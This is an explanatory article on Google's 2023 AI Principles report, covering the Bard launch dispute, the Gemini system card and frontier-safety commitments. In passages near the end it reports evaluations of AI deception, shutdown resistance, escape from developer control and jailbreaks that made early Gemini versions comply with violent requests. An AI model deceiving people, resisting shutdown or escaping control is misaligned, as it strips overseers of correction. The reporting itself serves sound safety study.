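# Google's 2023 AI Principles Progress Update: Bard, Gemini and the Reports That Followed

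## The AI Principles and Google's reports on them up to 2022

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) is the company's fifth annual report on how it applies its AI Principles, the rules it wrote in 2018 for its own AI work. The 49-page report covers the year Google launched the Bard chatbot and Gemini, the family of models that later powered Bard. Google published it in January 2024, according to a Wired article that the news site OODA Loop excerpted.

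Much of the 2023 edition concerns generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, or prompt. Chatbots such as Bard use a large language model, which engineers train on a vast body of text. The model learns statistical patterns of which words go together, then builds an answer one word at a time by choosing among the likely next words. This method does not guarantee that the answer is true or harmless. In its appendix on Bard, Google lists false statements, or "hallucinations", among the technology's known limits.

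The rules Google applied to these systems, and its procedure for applying them, predate the systems and go back to a dispute over military work.

### The principles of 2018

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage as part of Project Maven. The news site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, and employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it. The petition also called for a clear and enforced policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). More than 4,000 employees signed and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). At the start of June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019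 with no follow-up contract. Pichai published the AI Principles six days later.

The AI Principles have two parts. The first lists seven objectives. Google committed to build AI that benefits society and avoids unfair bias, to build and test it for safety, to keep it accountable to people, to design privacy into it, to uphold high scientific standards, and to make it available for uses consistent with the other six objectives. The last objective includes four things to consider: how easily someone could turn the technology to a harmful use, whether it is unique or already widely available, how large its effect would be, and whether Google is providing a general tool or a custom one.

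The second part names four areas in which Google would neither build AI nor put it to use:

1. Anything that does harm on balance, or probably will. If a project carried a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it judged the benefits to be substantially greater than the risks, and would build in suitable safety limits.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help others to injure them.
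3. Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in breach of internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The first exclusion is a balancing test that Google itself applies. The other three are firmer, though they depend on terms that Google left undefined. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it was unclear which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", and that Google had not specified which international norms it meant. The exclusions also gave the petitioners less than they had asked for. Google said in the same post that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Whether the second exclusion would have ruled out Project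 Maven is debatable, because software that labels objects in drone footage does not injure anyone directly but may help someone choose a target.

The principles had some early effect on Google's business. In October 2018 Google withdrew its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. Fortune (2018) noted that Google also had a commercial complaint, because it wanted the Pentagon to split the contract among several suppliers. The exclusions applied throughout the period that the first five reports cover. They stood until February 2025, when Google removed the explicit ban on weapons work, as Quartz reported, along with the rest of the list.

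### How a review works

Google founded a central Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to put the principles into practice, starting with about half a dozen full-time employees, according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*. The team ran AI Principles reviews, internal assessments of whether a project fits the principles and what must change before launch. Six months after publishing the principles, Google had completed more than 100 reviews, VentureBeat reported.

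According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), a review usually starts with a request, which any employee can make for a product, research paper or partnership. The central team also looks for risky projects in the company's pipeline. Reviewers check the project against the principles and search a library of past cases for similar ones. They consult specialists in fields such as human rights or privacy when needed.

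They then estimate the risk. The rule appears in Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), and amounts to this:

risk = magnitude of the harm × likelihood × frequency

Reviewers use it to gauge the "inherent" risk, the risk before anyone adds safeguards, and so to decide which problems matter most. They also consider the harm of *not* launching, since a product might relieve some existing harm. In Google's example, software that helps specialists diagnose disease may raise worries about fairness or privacy, which reviewers have to weigh against its value to patients whom medicine currently serves badly.

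An example with made-up figures shows how this reasoning works. A program checks 100,000 photographs of skin a year for signs of cancer. It misses a cancer in one photograph in a thousand and raises a false alarm in one in fifty. A reviewer might rate the severity of a missed cancer at 50 and that of a false alarm, which leads to a second appointment, at 1. The risk from missed cancers is then 50 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 5,000, and the risk from false alarms is 1 × 0.02 × 100,000, or 2,000. Because missed cancers carry the greater risk, the reviewer proposes that a doctor recheck every photograph the program clears. If the doctors catch four out of five of the missed cancers, that risk drops to 1,000. If the clinics would miss 400 cancers a year without the program, the risk of not launching it is 20,000 on the same scale, so the likely decision is to launch with the doctor's check in place.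 However, these totals don't show which patients are harmed. If most of the remaining misses were in patients with dark skin, the program would conflict with the principle on unfair bias even though its total risk was low.

Reviewers can approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or call for more thorough rework. Hard or precedent-setting cases go to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. The council can change a project substantially or stop it. All its members work at Google, and its task includes weighing ethical risks against business opportunities.

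Weighing the harm of not launching gives reviewers a good deal of discretion, because almost any product has some benefit that a delay would postpone. The people best placed to estimate that benefit are often the ones who want to launch. Reviews have still led Google to give up some products. From 2019 a review committee in its cloud business repeatedly turned down products for assessing creditworthiness, because it judged that the data and technology of the day could produce unequal results by gender and race. In 2020 Google paused all custom AI work of that kind, and a year later it said the pause was still in force.

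Google often released only part of its research when the work could be misused. One case in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the first report in the series, involved a way to adapt a speech synthesiser to new voices with much less data. The method could help people who had lost their own voice, but it could also help impostors, so Google published the paper and withheld the code and models. It did much the same in 2020 with a study of how forgers might evade deepfake detectors.

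The council considered large language models in 2021. It ruled that research on them could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review.

### What Google disclosed in 2022

In the 2022 edition, Google reported "hundreds" of ethics reviews by the central team during the year, including some requested by the teams behind the Assistant, Ads, YouTube and Search. Google had also counted its reviewed projects in "hundreds" in the 2019 and 2020 editions, so readers cannot tell from the reports whether the work was growing.

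In its one general sentence about results, Google wrote that most reviews end in approval if the team applies the reviewers' suggestions. The sentence appears in a paragraph about fairness consultations and may describe only those. Google did not say how many projects it had sent back or stopped.

Reviewers consistently asked for documentation of models and datasets. A model card is a short, structured document that describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Google often compares it to a nutrition label. A data card is the equivalent for a dataset and includes details such as where the data came from.

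Google also relied on adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model or product fail or produce harmful output so that engineers can fix the faults. A product-fairness team called ProFair did some of this work with help from trained volunteers, whose number rose from 75 to 423 within the year. Google acknowledged that test prompts written by people can lack variety, and that the failures they miss may appear only after launch.

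LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google built for open-ended conversation, is one of the two cases from that year that matter most for what came later. Members of the public could try it through the AI Test Kitchen, an online space for experimental applications. By the time of the report, LaMDA had gone through eleven separate AI Principles reviews. The concerns were unfair bias, factual errors, and people's tendency to see human traits in a machine that talks. The executive council also completed two reviews of LaMDA in 2022, and decided to put careful development, testing and guardrails "above speeding the technology to market".

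The other case was Imagen, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, which the report treats together with a similar model, Parti. Reviewers saw that a model that could draw people could also produce deepfakes, pornography and demeaning stereotypes, so Google at first blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried Imagen were disappointed, especially because other companies' models had no such block. Researchers then looked for a narrower rule. They generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether an existing classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, could pick out the photorealistic ones. It could, and Google began to allow pictures of people as long as no face looked like a photograph.

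That dealt with part of the deepfake problem but not with the stereotypes. Imagen relied on a language component trained on uncurated web text. Google's preliminary tests found that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It showed social and cultural biases even in pictures of objects and events with no people in them. Google decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards. The case is better evidence than the number of reviews that the process could hold back a product, because Google named the product, described its faults and stated its decision. It also shows that staff were already comparing Google's restrictions with what competitors allowed.

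During 2022 Google expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google presented this as a sign that its governance was maturing. The team's new framework for assessing risk drew on that office's methods, and Google said it also matched upcoming regulation in the United States and the European Union. These changes brought ethics review closer to the way a large company ordinarily manages legal and business risk, which could give reviewers more reach across the company but also narrow their questions to those a regulator would ask.

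On 30 November 2022 the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, and let anyone with an account use it free of charge. Google had a conversational model of its own but had chosen to wait. Waiting had done the company little visible harm while no rival offered the public anything similar, but ChatGPT's release made the disadvantage obvious. The Google council that weighed business opportunities against ethical risks now had a much larger opportunity to consider. Google's management responded with an internal "code red", and the company released Bard to the public within four months.

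Google's introduction of the 2022 report reflected none of this. On 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Croak and Gennai (2023), in *Responsible AI*, presented the report as the company's most comprehensive account so far of how it applied the principles. Marian Croak headed Google's responsible AI research and Jen Gennai headed the Responsible Innovation team. They wrote that strong governance meant finding and reducing risks before a launch, and that this was "especially urgent in 2023".

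## Bard's launch and the reviews of 2023

ChatGPT's release changed the work of Google's reviewers. Google wrote in its report on 2023 that most of the year's reviews dealt with putting generative AI research models into products and features. Management wanted those products released quickly.

### The review system

Google wrote that it conducts AI Principles reviews for "all generative AI projects". It pays particular attention to large-scale applications in nine areas: work for governments; social impact; the environment; health and fitness; money, schooling and jobs; surveillance and biometrics; systems that rank, recommend or personalise content; essential technical infrastructure; and wearables, ambient computing and technology that responds to emotions. Search, YouTube and advertising all depend on ranking and personalisation, so the list covers most of Google's business and shows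 little about what reviewers prioritise.

The ethics review is one step in a pre-launch process that also includes technical safety tests and the usual privacy and security reviews. During 2023 Google moved more of this work into enterprise risk management, the system it uses to track risks across the company. A single process now checks early product designs against existing law, forthcoming legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles. Google said this would help it handle the growing number of generative AI reviews and comply with new rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

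The risk system also supports what Google called "first-line reviews" of AI issues. In corporate risk management, the first line is usually the team that builds the product, backed by independent specialists. Google did not say who did its first-line reviews, but a January 2023 New York Times story, reprinted by Khaleej Times, reported that the company planned to find ways for teams developing AI to review their own work. Self-review is quick, but the reviewers have a stake in the launch they are judging.

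Google also wrote a policy on what its generative models must not produce, which it recommends for all its generative AI products. The policy rules out harmful content such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and gore. It also rules out content that helps people obtain dangerous goods or services, and malicious content such as spam and phishing. In separate guidelines on misinformation and unfair bias, Google asks for either neutral answers based on authoritative, consensus facts or answers that present several perspectives. Decisions about what Bard could say influenced the company-wide policy.

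Google makes an exception when showing or translating offensive material has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic benefit. Under such a rule, a historian could ask Bard to translate a wartime propaganda leaflet, but Bard should refuse to write new propaganda in the same style. The software has to infer the purpose from a few words, so it will sometimes be wrong. Google tests its products for violations of the policy but did not report how often it found them.

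Google drew three practices from the year's reviews and published them for other developers. *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google* (Doshi, 2023) presented them to a US Senate forum in November. The first is to "design for responsibility", which means a team writes down the possible harms before it builds the product, then chooses training data, filters and model adjustments that address them. The second is adversarial testing, which covers both malicious prompts and innocent ones that happen to produce a harmful answer. The third is clear explanation, which means telling people when they are dealing with generative AI, how to give feedback and what they can control.

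Google uses feedback from more than 1,000 employees to automate more of its adversarial testing. These employees represent 39 countries and regions and speak over 85 languages, and more than half live and work outside the United States. Their diversity partly addresses a weakness Google acknowledged in 2022, that test prompts written by people can lack variety, although they all work for the same technology company.

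### More than 500 reviews

Google "more than doubled" its AI Principles reviews in 2023, to more than 500. It had described the 2022 total only as "hundreds", which suggests at least 200. If the 2023 total was only just above 500, the 2022 total was at most about 250.

That is close to the pace of 2018, when the first six months of reviews ran at a little over 200 a year. On these figures, the annual number may have barely grown for four years and then doubled in one. But the figures are comparable only if Google counted the same thing each time. Its 2022 figure counted reviews by the central team, while some product areas had their own specialised review processes in 2023. If Google included those in the 500, part of the increase comes from wider counting.

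The total does not show how many projects Google refused or changed. It also leaves out projects that nobody submitted for review, and because Google did not say how many generative AI projects it had, readers cannot work out what share were reviewed. In 2018 Google had reported some results along with its count, such as changes to its research on visual speech recognition, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*.

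Google wrote that it releases generative AI products to the public only after they have incorporated "recommended or conditional mitigations". This was its one statement about how much force the reviews had. It covers advice on how to make a product safer but not advice to hold a product back, which some reviewers gave about Bard.

### Universal Dubbing and photorealistic people

The clearest trade-off in the 2023 report involves Universal Dubbing, an AI service that dubs videos and matches the speaker's lips to the new words. The same technique could be used to make a highly believable deepfake. But Google and partners at the University of Arizona found that non-native English speakers learned the language faster when they watched realistic, automatically dubbed video. Reviewers approved the project for research and education only, with strict control over access. As Google expanded the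 service, it added further guardrails and limited access to authorised partners.

In terms of Google's risk rule, restricted access lowers the likelihood and frequency of harm from deepfakes, because far fewer people can make them, but it doesn't reduce the magnitude of the harm from each one. It also reduces the benefit, since most language learners can't use the service either. Google didn't report the size of the study or of the learning gain, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefit was as clear as the reviewers thought. This kind of approval suits a product with a small, identifiable group of users. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that Google wanted to offer to everyone.

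Google was less restrictive in 2023 with photorealistic images of people, which it had blocked in Imagen in 2022. It weighed the danger of deepfakes and misinformation against the value of high-quality pictures to small businesses and creators, and decided to release the technology with strict testing, filters and classifiers. Deepfakes were a known risk in both years, but by 2023 Google had a new safeguard, SynthID, which puts an invisible watermark in an image's pixels. It offered this only to a limited number of cloud customers. Its competitors also had image generators on the market, as Google's staff had pointed out a year earlier.

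### Google's account of Bard

Google gave two dates for Bard's launch in the same report. It wrote "early 2023" in the case study but put the "initial launch" in May in a passage on accountability. The dates differ because Google released Bard in stages. On 6 February it opened Bard to trusted testers, using a small version of LaMDA that needed less computing power and so could serve more people (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). On 21 March it invited the public in the United States and Britain to sign up (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*). On 10 May it ended the waitlist and opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories (Hsiao, 2023, *What’s ahead for Bard*). By then Bard ran on PaLM 2, a more capable model.

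Bard launched in March and became widely available in May. Hsiao confirmed the March launch in a May post, where she wrote that Google had launched Bard "less than two months" before. The difference between the two dates matters because reviewers raised their objections before the March release.

In its case study, Google described the launch as gradual, so that the Bard team could learn from trusted testers with varied backgrounds and make adjustments. Bard did launch in stages, but it went from its first outside testers to 180 countries in only 93 days. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had picked the small group of testers itself and would not say how many people it would admit from the waitlist.

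Before the release, hundreds of employees volunteered to try to make Bard break Google's policies, according to Doshi. Testers also looked for situations where users might mistake Bard for a person, a concern that reviewers had already raised about LaMDA. Google responded by limiting Bard's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human. It also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep Bard on topic and to discourage people from treating it as a person.

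Other measures depended on the user. People could rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, report a problem, and store or delete their activity. A "Google it" button suggested search queries for checking an answer. Hsiao and Collins acknowledged the need for such checks in their announcement by including an answer in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. The button helps most when someone already doubts an answer, but they also warned that these models can present false information confidently.

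### The decision to release Bard

Press accounts of the same months describe Google as rushing. Its Advanced Technology Review Council, the executive committee that decides hard cases, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to discuss planned products. According to a presentation the New York Times described in January, Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve products faster. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

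Bloomberg published the fullest account, which SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) dates to 19 April 2023. The investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Workers said that leaders had declared the "code red" by December and had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

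In the same month, Jen Gennai told her Responsible Innovation team at a meeting that faster releases might need some compromises. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready. Engineers would still have to reach 100 percent on child safety, but on fairness, she said, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the score, but if it was the share of test prompts that a product handled acceptably, a pass mark of 85 percent would allow fifteen times as many failures as the 99 percent she mentioned for comparison.

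One employee who tried Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would end in a crash. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard was contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts. Others at the company told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

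In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google opened Bard to the public soon after.

The New York Times had reported on the same evaluation earlier in April, in a story that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Two people familiar with the process said two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. The reporters also reviewed a recording in which Gennai described a meeting between the council and Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer. By her account, Walker told the executives that releasing AI was "the company priority", asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives said they would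 maintain safety standards.

Gennai disputed this account. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with continued training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration".

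Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply the AI Principles. Bloomberg noted that Google's responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including the head of governance and programmes. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

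In 2024, an anonymous former senior employee repeated the claim about the edited evaluation in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. This person added that Google assigned reviews through an online form with no alerts and usually no deadlines, often to people without a technical background. Google said the claims were old, came from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products. The interview adds little independent support for the claim about the evaluation, since the same person may have spoken to Bloomberg or the Times.

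### Where the accounts conflict

Gennai's statements leave no dispute that her team evaluated Bard, that she changed the analysis, and that senior executives decided to proceed. The claims that she removed a recommendation and that she added new risks do not contradict each other, since she could have done both in the same document. Her explanation that reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against the release makes more sense if they had done so. The conflict is over whether she understated the severity of the risks, and settling it would require comparing the two versions of the evaluation.

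Referring a hard case to senior executives was consistent with Google's published procedure. The rule that reviewers could not advise against an experiment is harder to reconcile with it. In 2021 the council had said that Google should not launch a large language model without a full AI Principles review, and a review is hardly full if the reviewers cannot recommend waiting. Google used the word "launched" for Bard's March release in both Hsiao's post and the 2023 report, which would weaken any argument from the company that an experiment is not a launch.

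Other statements are easier to reconcile. A product can undergo adversarial testing, adopt every recommended safeguard and still score 85 percent on fairness. The internal debates could also have led to a waitlist, disclaimers and guardrails, but not the delay reviewers wanted. Google promised "tough lessons learned" in the introduction to its 2023 report but mentioned no objections to Bard's release. In the conclusion, it complained that some observers had reduced the moment to a "competitive AI race". The "code red" and the recording of Gennai suggest that Google's own executives saw the moment in much the same way.

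Two employees told Bloomberg in April that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary", except for research papers, the cloud division's own process and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. This claim is the hardest to assess, but older evidence supports it. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that teams that sought out reviews, such as YouTube, were the exception. Google itself wrote in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* that product teams applied responsible practices "even if not in formal reviews".

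Google's later statement that it reviews all generative AI projects covers a narrower group of products and describes its practice at the end of the year. Doshi told the Senate forum in November that Google had "significantly expanded" its reviews of early-stage AI work, so reviews could have been mostly voluntary in April and compulsory for generative AI by December. Google did not say when the rule took effect. If it meant that the rule had applied all year, its account contradicts that of the two employees.

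## Gemini and the frontier safety commitments of 2023

Google released Gemini in December 2023 in three sizes. Nano ran on users' devices, Pro was a mid-sized model for general use, and Ultra was the most capable. Google started adding Nano and Pro to its products immediately, and Bard began using a specially tuned version of Pro in English in more than 170 countries and territories. Google initially limited Ultra to selected customers, partners, developers and safety experts, and planned to offer it to developers and businesses in early 2024.

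The test results support that order. *Gemini* (2023), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team, states that Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Pro scored below OpenAI's GPT-4 on eight of nine text tests, so most of what it could do was already available elsewhere. Ultra was more likely to have abilities not yet seen in any public model.

### The system card for Bard

The progress report has an eight-page appendix on the December version of Bard. The appendix is a pilot of a new kind of document, the generative AI system card. Unlike a model card, a system card covers a whole product, including its filters, warnings and user controls. Google wrote this one for people without technical training, such as auditors, policymakers, journalists, advertisers and users.

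Google trained Gemini Pro on publicly available web documents, books and code, along with images, audio and video. It did not name any datasets or give their size. Engineers filtered out harmful and poor-quality material and removed the questions they planned to test the model on, since a model that has already seen a question can answer it from memory. They chose the mix of data by testing different mixes on smaller models.

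The next stage was fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use. Engineers first trained the model on examples of good answers. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and the model is trained to produce answers that the program scores highly. A model can avoid harm by refusing every request, so Google also had to reward helpfulness.

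Before launch, several teams asked Bard large sets of hostile and sensitive questions with its safeguards in place and measured how often it gave unsafe answers. They also attacked it in particular areas and looked for patterns in the failures. After the AI Principles review, Google added more testing by its own employees. It warned users to double-check Bard's answers and not to rely on them for medical, legal or financial advice. It also listed the personal data it collects: location, conversations, feedback and usage.

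The card contains no results from any of these tests. Google wrote that its methods dealt with "a majority of identified text harm cases" without making answers noticeably less helpful, but a majority could be any share above half. Google also wrote that its staff check that the rates of unsafe answers "meet launch goals", but gave neither the rates nor the goals. The scores that Bloomberg reported from Jen Gennai's team meeting are more specific than anything in the card.

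In a closing note, Google explained some of the omissions. It called its safety strategy and classifiers "highly confidential, commercially sensitive, and proprietary", and wrote that publishing details could expose users and the public to security and safety risks. It left out the model's size, training methods and computing power for the same reasons. It hoped to share more later with "appropriate third parties" while staying competitive.

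The security argument is reasonable for the classifiers, because someone who knows how a filter works can write prompts that get past it. It is weaker for the model's size. In the technical report, Google gave the sizes of the two Nano models as 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Competition probably explains better than safety why it didn't give Pro's size. Neither reason applies well to an overall rate of unsafe answers, which would help an attacker very little and would have been useful to the auditors and policymakers Google was writing for.

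### What the technical report added

*Gemini* made the same claim about the majority of text harms, but explained the method. It listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and dangerous suggestions. People or a language model wrote questions likely to provoke each one, and the Gemini Team compared the model's answers. Where the team found a weakness, it had a language model revise the answers to follow Google's content policy, then trained Gemini on the revised versions. In one test, someone asked for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An earlier Bard wrote the page, while a version with Gemini Pro objected and suggested reliable sources.

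The team also reported that training aimed at factual answers cut the share of inaccurate ones from 7.9 to 3.4 percent on a set of fact-seeking questions. On questions with no proper answer, such as those with a false premise, Gemini Pro acknowledged the problem 69 percent of the time, up from zero. The model had no access to a search engine, and the questions weren't a sample of what people ask Bard, so 3.4 percent isn't Bard's error rate. The figure would still have been more informative to readers of the system card than the advice to double-check.

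A group outside the development team ran tests using questions withheld from the developers. The tests included dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model could enable severe harm in areas such as biological hazards, persuasion and cybersecurity. The December version of the report has no results for these evaluations, but the team promised more detail before Ultra became generally available.

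Google later supplied much of this in an expanded version of the Gemini report. Gemini Ultra could solve entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with those that needed longer planning. Studies with human participants had mixed results overall, though the models sometimes deceived or influenced people. Software agents built on the models weren't close to succeeding at most tasks involved in acquiring resources and improving themselves. Experts reviewed the models' answers to 50 hostile questions for each of three dangers (biological, radiological and nuclear), and the team concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm. The team also reported that simple tricks got early versions to go along with requests that promoted violence and self-harm.

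Independent groups also tested a December version of Ultra for several weeks. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, but had no access to the model's weights. The team described these conditions and published none of the groups' findings.

### Promises to governments

The outside groups' subjects came partly from eight voluntary commitments that Google and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues quote the text at length in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies promised to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, assist hackers, control physical systems or copy themselves. They also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, limit access to unreleased model weights to staff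 who needed it, and set up programmes to detect insider threats. For significant new models, they promised to publish reports covering safety tests and important limitations.

The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were among the examples of that frontier. By Google's own test scores, Gemini Ultra met this threshold but Gemini Pro probably did not. The Bard system card therefore probably went beyond what the commitments required.

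Google's progress report covers the commitments in a single sentence in its introduction, with a link to a separate account of Google's work on each one, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*. Some entries in that account are specific, such as the one on an internal "Hack-AI-thon" where hundreds of employees held more than 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a language model. Other entries fit the commitments poorly. Under the commitment to share information about dangerous capabilities, Google listed a "Bard x Safety kiosk" at a conference of state legislatures. Its most recent example for the commitment to report on its models was a midyear update on the AI Principles.

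Google also founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies planned to use this industry body to identify good practices, support safety research and share information with governments and one another. By October they had begun developing a process for disclosing dangerous capabilities they found in their models. The progress report mentions the forum in a list of organisations and in one bullet point.

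Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) contains the year's most detailed plan. Google's AI laboratory wrote it in October to answer questions from the British government. The laboratory was considering a system that would sort frontier models into risk categories. Before training, staff would assign a model to a category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, they would watch for performance well above the forecast. After training, they would apply the safeguards for that category, which an expert committee could relax if the evidence allowed. For riskier models, the safeguards might include strict information security and the ability to withdraw a version already in use.

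Google DeepMind was exploring this system and did not promise to adopt it. It wrote that models at the time were unlikely to need such methods and that it was still developing the tests. It acknowledged that evaluations are not a failsafe, and that deciding what score makes a model "safe enough" is a value judgement that someone has to make legitimately. In 2024 the idea became the more concrete Frontier Safety Framework. The progress report mentions the British summit twice, as an event and in a list of meetings Google attended, but neither mention covers the plan.

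### Testing for extreme risks

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres set out the reasoning behind these tests. They define extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society.

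A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model *could* cause such harm, while an alignment evaluation measures whether it *would*, for example because it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists attempts to shut it down. A developer could run both kinds of test on a practice computer network with a hidden security flaw. The developer would test capability by asking the model to break in, and alignment by giving it routine maintenance work on the network and watching whether it exploits the flaw without being asked.

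The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, among them hacking, deception, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and escaping the developer's control. It advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or its own goals are harmful. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need strong evidence that it behaves as intended and strong controls against misuse.

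The paper also describes how test results should affect training. A developer should test smaller models before a large training run and keep testing during the run. If the results are worrying enough, it should delay or pause the run, find the cause, and then change its methods or train a weaker model. The paper warns developers against making firm promises to customers or investors about release dates, so that they remain free to switch to a less risky model.

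Google discussed this work in one paragraph of the progress report's research chapter. Shevlane and colleagues had written that the evaluations would become "critical" for decisions about training, deployment and security, but Google wrote that they were "likely to inform" such decisions. It left out the paper's advice on delaying and pausing, and did not say what level of capability would lead it to stop training or hold back a model. The paper does not set such a level either, and Google DeepMind was still designing the tests. But Google could have explained who would decide and what evidence they would need. In the same report, it told customers to expect Gemini Ultra in early 2024.

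### Whether Google kept its commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies had carried out the White House commitments. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents that 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole group settled the roughly one case in four where the two disagreed. Google met 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7 percent. Only OpenAI, at 83.3 percent, and Anthropic, at 80 percent, scored higher. The average was 53 percent.

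| Commitment | Google | Average | What Google missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 67% | 35% | Covering every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 75% | 53% | Sharing with government |
| Security of model weights | 33% | 23% | Secure storage; insider-threat detection |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 50% | 34% | Bounties or prizes for finding unsafe behaviour |
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 92% | None |
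| Public reporting | 86% | 64% | Reporting on adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 100% | 55% | None |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

A missed indicator reflects too little public evidence, not necessarily a broken promise. For example, Google got no credit for detecting insider threats, although Google DeepMind had told the British government that it had a team dedicated to them.

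The method can also be too generous, because it relies on what companies publish about themselves. Only Google and the start-up Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. Google earned it by building safety assessments into its launch process and authorising the teams to block malicious users. The method excludes press reports, so the accounts of Gennai overruling her reviewers on Bard could not count against the company. The researchers were still sceptical of some corporate claims. They quote a sentence from Google's account of its commitments, about protecting unreleased models, as an example of a claim made without proof. Google used almost the same words in the progress report.

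Other researchers have criticised the design of such commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies, including those to the White House, as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. Companies can revise their commitments unilaterally, and a company that spends less on safety can undercut its rivals. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the policies that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They found the wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

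Vague wording also made a 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to settle. Google made the model free to everyone on 25 March without publishing a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI.

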